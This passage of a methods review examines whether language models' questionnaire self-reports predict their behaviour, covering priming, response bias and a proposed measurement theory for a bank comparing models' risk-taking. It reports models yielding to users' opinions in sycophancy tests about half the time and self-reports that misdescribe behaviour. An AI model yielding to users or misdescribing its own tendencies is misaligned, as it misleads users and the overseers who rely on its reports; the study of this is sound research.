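Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Han and colleagues who studied contaminated questionnaires, tested the link between models' traits and their behaviour on tasks in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation to 12 post-trained models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a comparison of six small models, Big Five scores varied 40% less after post-training than before.

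The models then did text versions of psychological tasks:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a few cause a loss.
- In an implicit-bias test, the model sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under the names of two social groups.
- In an honesty test, the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates its confidence in the same answers again.
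- In a sycophancy test, the model judges a moral dilemma, then judges it again after a user has expressed the opposite opinion.

For each model, the team estimated how its trait scores related to its behaviour over 27 runs that varied the system prompt, the temperature and the random draw. Only about 24% of the relations were statistically significant. Of these, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share was 82% for Qwen3 235B, a large open model from Alibaba and the only model clearly above chance.

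This is weaker evidence against traits than it looks. As with the repeated runs that Peereboom and colleagues analysed, a perfectly stable level of agreeableness would be the same in all 27 runs, so the scores would differ only because of noise, which can't predict sycophancy. The relations would then have the right sign only about half the time, as they did here, even if more agreeable models were always more sycophantic than less agreeable ones. To test for a trait, researchers have to compare models with each other or change one model's trait level.

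When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply (a coefficient of 3.95), but their sycophancy hardly changed (0.03, not significant). More agreeable people tend to conform more. The prompt changed how the models described themselves but had little effect on their behaviour, which supports the suspicion that persona studies mostly measure role-play on questionnaires.

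### Twenty-five models and their advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared models with each other. They started from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They removed statements that make no sense for an adviser, such as "I sweat when anxious", and reworded the others. For example, they turned a statement about putting yourself in the other person's shoes when upset into a recommendation to do so.

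They then generated 16 scenarios for each of the remaining 155 statements. In each scenario, a user asks for advice and describes two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one example, the user has seen a cheap trip to Iceland in a sale that ends in five minutes and hasn't checked her savings. Three people checked every scenario, leaving 2,262, and ten others chose the action they preferred in each.

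The models answered in their own words, though the prompt told them to commit to one action. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each reply to an action, and it agreed with the team on all 100 replies they checked. For the comparison with self-reports, the team used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When nearly everyone favours one action, a model might recommend it because it is obviously right, whatever the model's general tendency.

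All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is hard to interpret on its own. The scenarios divided people, with between 30% and 70% of human choices being impulsive, so a model that recommends the impulsive action 55% of the time might be no more impulsive than an ordinary person. Whether a model scores above 50% also depends on how tempting the researchers made each option.

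The models' ranking is better evidence because every model faced the same scenarios. For each trait, the models that rated themselves higher often did not show more of it in their advice. Contreras had also found that 25 models' rankings on self-report items were unrelated to their rankings on scenario items.

Noisy behaviour accounts for part of the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour in people, but it is a less likely explanation in language models. When Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 replies to the same scenario, on average more than 91% recommended the same action, even where people were evenly split. The self-reports could still be at fault. Meyer and colleagues found that most differences between models' questionnaire scores come from directional response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers, which can't be expected to predict the models' advice.

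### Questions about the task itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, asked whether models would do better with the kind of question that works best in people. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four kinds of task.

Each questionnaire named a policy for the coming task. For the card game, one version included statements that the model intended to stick to a loss-averse strategy in all 20 rounds, and the other named a gain-seeking strategy instead. The model rated the items from 1 to 7 and then did the task. The prompts did not tell it to act on its answers. Each model did this in 27 settings under both policies, which gives 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour. The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices fitted the policy named in the questionnaire.

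When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation within a model was .25 over all four tasks, and .40 without the implicit-bias task. The team compares the .40 with human results, which range from about .25 to .50. The two aren't quite comparable, because the human results describe differences between people, whereas here one model produced all 54 pairs, and the researchers had changed the policy for half of them.

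The average also differed greatly between models. It was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to act against its stated intentions.

The Big Five questionnaire did much worse, with best correlations of only .06 to .07 on the card game, sycophancy and honesty. Of 88 correlations, 3 were significant, fewer than the 4 or so expected by chance. But the analysis has the same limitation as the one by Han and colleagues, because it looks for changes within a model, and a stable trait doesn't change. The team confirmed this by repeating the questionnaire in a matching conversation, where the new scores correlated with the old ones at only .01 to .10. Comparing average scores between the 11 models gave one clear relation that fits human findings, in which models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, but with so few models and eight such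 comparisons, this could be a fluke.

### Text in the context or a lasting tendency

Questionnaire answers and behaviour can correlate within one conversation for two reasons. Training may have given the model some lasting state that affects both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling. Or the questionnaire may influence the behaviour because its text is still in the context window, which they call priming. For example, a model that has just written that it will stick to its own judgement may then act consistently with that answer.

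Running the task in a fresh conversation removes the priming but not any lasting state. For each task, the table shows the correlations for the item group with the highest correlation.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one condition and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
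| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The collapse for sycophancy is good evidence of priming. The models almost never gave in to the user after a questionnaire about independent judgement, but gave in 43% of the time after one about deferring when uncertain. With no questionnaire, they gave in 55% of the time. A company that ran the questionnaire and the test together could therefore conclude that its model resists pressure, and release it, when the model gives in to users about half the time.

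The questionnaire can have this effect without mentioning the task. Right after filling in the Big Five items, the models gave in only 17% of the time, and in the card game they turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. Giving the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation therefore changes the behaviour the researcher is trying to predict.

Honesty kept most of its correlation, which Kocielnik and colleagues cautiously read as a sign of a common cause. But the result depends on a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of .86 to .97 across separate conversations, while seven others had .15 or less. Over all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

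The team replaced the 27 settings with 30 personas, such as a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Self-reports became more repeatable across conversations, but no model whose correlation had disappeared recovered it. For honesty, the correlation fell further, from .53 to .38.

### Counting a negative correlation as support

On the implicit-bias task, models that endorsed unbiased sorting tended to follow that policy poorly, which gave the correlation of −.59. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this result consistent with theory. They cite studies in which people's stated attitudes and implicit-bias scores usually have a weak positive correlation, about .15 to .25, but occasionally a negative one. One explanation for the negative cases is "compensatory effort", in which people who try hard to suppress a bias show it more.

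The article doesn't report that the team predicted the sign of the correlation in advance, and it gives more than one expectation. An appendix describes the task as a negative control, a case where the theory shouldn't apply, because the test targets associations outside deliberate control. The correlation should then have been close to zero. The same appendix says that safety training might produce the reversal found in some people. A positive correlation would have matched the usual human result, so almost any outcome could have been explained.

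The headline figures depend on which sign is taken to support the theory. The team reports that 41 of 77 correlations were significant and in the predicted direction, about 21 times the rate expected by chance. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations on the implicit-bias task. Without them, the count is 33, still far above chance. Nine correlations on the other tasks were significant in the wrong direction. In the averages, the negative correlations on the implicit-bias task count against the theory, and the comparison with people uses the average that leaves them out.

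The negative correlation also has a simpler explanation, which follows from the scoring. Suppose a model always shows the same bias, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its behaviour then fits the policy of fast, intuitive sorting at 0.8 and the policy of unbiased sorting at 0.2. If the model rates its intention at 6 for the unbiased policy and 4 for the intuitive one, its 54 pairs fall on two points, (6, 0.2) and (4, 0.8), and the correlation is −1. This happens because the model prefers the unbiased policy on the questionnaire but still sorts in a biased way, not because trying to be fair has made it more biased.

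Several of the team's results fit this explanation. The models' bias scores were almost the same with and without the questionnaire in the conversation, and the plotted data for this task form two separate clouds, one for each policy. Kocielnik and colleagues themselves write that the correlation reflects a step between the policies. They also paired the two policies in an analysis of the raw bias score, where a positive correlation means that stronger intentions to be unbiased go with more bias. The correlation was only .16, which the team also described as consistent with compensatory effort.

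The models' self-reports seem to have been wrong about their behaviour on this task. That matters to anyone who wants to use self-reports to check for bias, as Kocielnik and colleagues warn. But treating this failure as a success for the theory behind the questionnaire makes the theory hard to test.

A theory is harder to test if it can explain a correlation of either sign. Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 0.5, and that if it is false, a strong correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the theory predicts a negative sign with probability 0.9, a negative result raises its probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, and a positive result lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. If compensatory effort is as likely to apply as not, the theory predicts both signs equally, and its probability stays at 0.5 whichever sign researchers find. Compensatory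 effort then works like the weak auxiliary assumptions that Meehl complained about.

Researchers could test the assumption separately by telling a model, with increasing emphasis, to avoid stereotypes while sorting the words, and measuring the raw bias score each time. If compensatory effort explains the negative correlation, the bias should grow with the emphasis. If the bias stays the same or shrinks, the correlation needs another explanation, and researchers would have to decide before the next study which sign of the correlation would count against their theory.

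## What a stated measurement theory for a transformer would specify

Before giving a language model a test, researchers can write down how they think the test works and which results would count against them. Such a measurement theory would have to specify:

1. the system that counts as the respondent
2. the attribute, and the values it can take
3. what the attribute differs across, such as models, versions, personas or contexts
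4. how the attribute, item, format and context determine the probability of each answer
5. each response bias, as a separate term
6. the behaviour that the score should predict, and in which contexts
7. the interventions that should change the score
8. the result that would refute the claim

Willingness to take risks is a useful example because the evidence about it is mixed. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes it as the disposition for which earlier studies most consistently failed to link models' self-reports to their behaviour. But in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), most models kept their relative position across tasks as different as navigating a drone and deciding which patients to treat first. Suppose a bank wants to compare several models' willingness to take risks before letting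 one advise customers.

### Which system, which attribute, which contexts

The bank should test the system it would actually use: the exact model version, with the bank's own system prompt, settings and tools. The same network with a different system prompt would count as a different respondent. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, include tools, memory, interface and safety training among the conditions of measurement because each can change a model's apparent profile.

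The bank could define willingness to take risks as a tendency to recommend the more uncertain of two options with the same expected value, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $50. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model at 3 would have no preference between such options, and one at 4 would lean towards the riskier one. The customer's case should state the odds, because otherwise a model that overestimates the danger would look like one that dislikes risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* makes a similar distinction by defining risk attitude as what turns a given perception of danger into action.

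The bank also has to assume that willingness differs between models and stays fairly steady within each one, across conversations and across advice on savings, loans and insurance. If a model favoured risk with savings but avoided it with insurance, a single score could not describe that model.

This assumption also determines the statistical analysis. The bank is comparing models, so each model counts as one observation, however many answers it gives. Lin cites work in which standard errors that ignored such grouping were too small by a factor of three or more.

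### An equation with more ways to be wrong

Meyer and colleagues' equation splits an answer into a trait, a directional response bias and noise. The bank could add terms for desirability and familiarity:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ*d*ⱼ + *k*ⱼ*f*ᵢ*g*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

As before, *θ* is the trait level, *m* the midpoint of the scale, *k* the keying (+1 or −1), *b* the bias towards high or low ratings, and *ε* noise. The new term *d* is +1 if agreeing with the item makes the respondent look good and −1 if it makes them look bad, and *s* is how strongly the model favours answers that look good. *g* is 1 for a published item and 0 for a newly written one. *f* is the shift in the model's score if it has learned from its training text what profile usually goes with the published questionnaire.

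Separating *s* from *θ* is hard for some traits, such as neuroticism, where agreeing with almost any item looks bad. It is easier for risk, because people admire some risks and some kinds of caution.

| | Agreeing looks good | Agreeing looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement means more risk | "I encourage people to try bold ideas" | "I tell people to bet money they can't afford to lose" |
| Agreement means less risk | "I remind people to check what they could lose" | "I talk people out of anything new" |

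The equation gives an average rating, but a transformer produces a probability for every possible answer. Okada and colleagues handle this for ratings with a threshold for each point on the scale. For a choice between two options, the bank could adapt the formula that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin take from ability testing:

P(riskier option) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *c*))

Here *c* is the level of willingness at which a model would pick each option half the time, and *a* is how sharply its choices change around that level. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 3, a model with a willingness of 3.8 recommends the riskier option 69% of the time. If a customer could lose her savings, *c* might be 4, and the same model would recommend the riskier option only 45% of the time. A single cautious answer therefore doesn't show that a model is cautious.

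### Four explanations of the same score

Suppose a model averages 3.8 on a published risk scale on which every item is forward-keyed and flattering. This could reflect real willingness to take risks (*θ* = 3.8). Or its willingness could be 3, with the extra 0.8 due to a habit of choosing high numbers, the desirability of the items, or their familiarity. The table uses made-up numbers to show the answers each explanation predicts, before any reverse-scoring.

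| Test | Real willingness | High numbers (*b* = 0.8) | Desirability (*s* = 0.8) | Familiarity (*f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published items, forward-keyed, flattering | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Published items, reverse-keyed, unflattering | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Published items, forward-keyed, unflattering | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| New items, forward-keyed, flattering | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
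| Riskier option chosen in separate conversations | 69% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The reverse-keyed items detect a habit of choosing high numbers, the unflattering forward-keyed items detect a preference for flattering answers, and the new items detect familiarity. The choices in the last row distinguish real willingness from all three, as long as the riskier option comes first half the time and neither option is more flattering.

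Several influences can also add up. A model with *θ* = 2.5, *b* = 0.4, *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3 would score 3.8 on the published scale too, although it is slightly cautious. If the bank wrote new items of all four kinds, this model would average 2.9 on the forward-keyed items and 3.9 on the reverse-keyed ones, which gives a trait estimate of 3 + (2.9 − 3.9)/2 = 2.5. It would average 4.0 on the flattering items and 2.8 on the unflattering ones, and half the difference, 0.6, is *s*. Published items would give a trait estimate of 2.8, which exceeds the estimate from the new items by *f* = 0.3.

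Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the labels on half of the items as a correction. Doing so would also show whether the model's habit follows the numbers or the words.

Pairing statements of equal desirability is another way to remove *s*. But a model that picks a statement about risk over an equally flattering one about orderliness could be bold or just disorderly, so Okada and colleagues use a scoring model that estimates all the traits together instead of counting how often each trait's statements are chosen.

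The equation has no term for the influence of earlier answers on later ones, so the bank would have to ask each item in a fresh chat and test the advice in separate chats.

The unflattering items can also be extreme, which is a weakness. Telling people to bet money they can't afford to lose looks bad, but a moderately bold model might disagree with it only because the risk is extreme. The bank would need items that vary in how extreme they are but look equally bad.

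### Two terms that no questionnaire can separate

New items only measure familiarity if the model doesn't recognise what they measure. Song and colleagues found that models could often infer the construct from an item's text, and they point out that a model could then answer consistently without any stable disposition. If recognition has the same effect on new items as on published ones, *g* is 1 for every item and the two terms merge:

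*k*(*θ* − *m*) + *kf* = *k*((*θ* + *f*) − *m*)

A model with *θ* = 3.8 and *f* = 0 would then have the same expected answer to every item as a model with *θ* = 3.0 and *f* = 0.8, whatever the item's keying, labels or desirability. Adding items would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate *θ* from *f*.

The bank could still tell the two models apart by the share of their recommendations that were risky, 69% against 50%, but it would have to write its own cases, since lottery problems are common in textbooks. Researchers could also train two copies of a small model, one on text that includes risk questionnaires and one on text that doesn't. The models Kriegmair and Wulff tested include Olmo 3.1, whose developer publishes its training data, so anyone can check what the data contain.

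Other terms can be separate in the equation but hard to separate in practice. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study of 50 models, scores on a desirable-responding questionnaire had an absolute correlation of .91 with the main component across questionnaires. Suppose desirability and willingness overlapped as much across the bank's models, and the bank wanted to know which of the two predicts risky advice. The standard errors of their estimated effects would be about 2.4 times as large as if the two were unrelated (√(1/(1 − .91²))), and the bank would need almost six times as many models to recover the lost precision.

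### Predictions that could fail

The score should predict the model's advice. The bank could predict that models with higher scores will recommend the riskier option to new customers more often, in conversations that don't contain the questionnaire. If the questionnaire were in the conversation, it could prime the advice.

The theory would also state the limits of its prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues tested single exchanges and warn against extending their results to long tasks in which a model uses tools. A bank that wants a model to manage a portfolio over several weeks would have to test the model on that task separately.

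A measurement theory would specify which interventions should change the score and which should not. If developers train a copy of a model on bolder financial recommendations, its ratings and its advice should both become bolder. Swapping the labels should change neither. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, persona prompts in *The Personality Illusion* shifted models' self-reports on self-regulation but did not change how they played the card game. This result would count against a claim that the self-reports measure whatever drives the choices.

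The 2026 work also suggests a test that researchers can't run on people. They can look for the activation directions behind a model's self-reports and its risky choices, then steer each one. If steering one direction changes both the self-reports and the choices, a single disposition behind them becomes more plausible. If each direction changes only its own kind of output, the questionnaire probably measures something other than the willingness to recommend risks.

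Finally, the bank has to decide what would refute its claim. Suppose it needs a correlation of at least .50 between scores and advice, and tests 30 models. An observed correlation of .10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.27 to .44, which excludes .50, so it would refute the claim. An observed correlation of .20 would be inconclusive because its interval extends to .52. These intervals assume that the 30 models are independent, but models from the same family are not.

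Lin recommends registering one or a few such tests in advance and treating everything else as exploratory. Otherwise, a researcher can easily keep trying prompts and models until something correlates. Meyer and colleagues registered no hypotheses and describe their study as non-confirmatory, so their equation still needs a test with predictions fixed in advance.

### What existing proposals already specify

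Several proposals fill parts of the list.

| Proposal | What it specifies well | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's workflow | Respondent, unit of analysis, name of the construct, registered tests | The equation from attribute to answer |
| *Machine Psychometrics* | Testing conditions, domains of use, formulas for answers | Terms for desirability and familiarity |
| Contreras's questionnaire | Attributes found in models' own answers, a separate check on behaviour | Scores that predict the behaviour |
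| Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings | Separate terms for shared judgements, bias and individual differences | Any prediction about behaviour |

Lin's example is "selfhood", which he renames "self-referential response consistency". In one item, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could mean the physics, a metaphor or a film. The model chooses among four responses labelled A to D, such as answering directly or asking what the user meant. A model with a stable pattern should choose the same response however the researcher frames the situation.

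But a model that always chose C would also be perfectly consistent. Varying the order of the options, as Lin instructs, would reveal this, though a researcher who had written down a term for label preference would have known from the start to do so.

Lin asks for evidence from inside the network only when researchers use a model to explain human thinking. The bank could therefore omit this evidence, unless it wants to claim that willingness causes the ratings.

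Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin use signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they respond. A model may invent an answer because it can't tell that a question is unanswerable, or because it answers too readily even when it can tell. Signal detection theory already has a separate term for this readiness to answer, which is one kind of response tendency.

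Their profile of a model has eight dimensions, including calibration (whether its confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to suggestion. Two of the eight are not attributes in the sense of the list. "Drift monitoring" tracks how the other dimensions change between versions, and "distributional grounding" checks text by its word frequencies.

Questionnaires written for models start from the models' answers instead of a human theory. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras also had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the models' behaviour, with no judge rating models from its own developer. Because the questionnaire could fail this test, the gap between self-report and behaviour is informative.

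### What each view of validity would change

Researchers who accept human tests that pass the standard checks would add to the theory the correlations found in people between risk scores and other scales, and would see less need for interventions. Those who want to rebuild the tests would add rules for writing items, such as excluding items that assume the respondent has a body or savings.

On Kane's account, the list should also include the decision that the score is used to make. The bank would have to show that choosing a model by its score leads to better advice, and consider what happens to customers if the chosen model is too timid. Freiesleben would add relations to other constructs, such as how risk-taking should relate to numeracy.

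Borsboom would not define validity in terms of predicting advice, though the bank would still want that prediction for practical reasons. He would give the most weight to the interventions, which test whether willingness causes the ratings. Van Rooij and Guest would object to calling the model a respondent, but they would have less reason to object if the bank only counted risky recommendations.

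### Too many terms

The equation has too few unknowns to fit every possible set of results. It has four per model (*θ*, *b*, *s* and *f*). The bank's items vary in keying, desirability and novelty, which makes eight kinds of item and eight average ratings per model. That leaves four relations among the averages that could turn out wrong.

For example, the equation implies that familiarity shifts flattering and unflattering forward-keyed items by the same amount. If published wording raised the flattering ones by 0.6 and left the unflattering ones unchanged, the equation would be wrong.

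The bank could rescue it by adding another term, but each independent term uses up one of the four relations. After four additions, the equation would fit any eight averages and so predict none of them. Meyer and colleagues mention item difficulty and a preference for extreme or middle ratings as possible additions, and warn that these would demand more from the design.

Predicting new data is the better safeguard. Contreras looked for factors in the first 15 runs of each model and checked them on the next 15. But both halves came from the same models answering the same items, so agreement between them mainly shows that the answers are repeatable. The bank could estimate each model's four values from half of the items and predict its answers to the other half, then try the equation on models that weren't used to design it.

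### Too early

Others may think it is too early to specify a measurement theory for transformers. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether language models have stable dispositions, and Lin warns that evidence about one model version may not hold for a version released months later. A psychologist who wants robust phenomena before theories could reasonably ask researchers to find a stable pattern first.

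This is a good argument against spending months on precise estimates for a model that will soon disappear. But even a plain description, such as "this model recommends the riskier option 60% of the time", depends on the version, the system prompt, the kind of advice and the position of the options. A pattern can also be stable because the model consistently favors a particular option label. Meyer and colleagues' index of bias averaged 0.51 on risk measures and 0.30 on personality, so describing risk-taking without separating out bias would be especially misleading.

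The same equation could also apply to a new version of the model, though the four unknowns would need new values. If the new version needed a different equation, that would be a finding about how the versions differ.

Ten items of each of the eight kinds, asked in 20 fresh chats, come to only 1,600 short answers per model. Writing items that vary independently in keying, desirability and extremeness would take much longer than collecting those answers. The bank could therefore start by comparing the models' advice. If the models hardly differ in how often they recommend the riskier option to new customers, there is no difference in willingness for a questionnaire to measure, and the bank can choose a model on other grounds.
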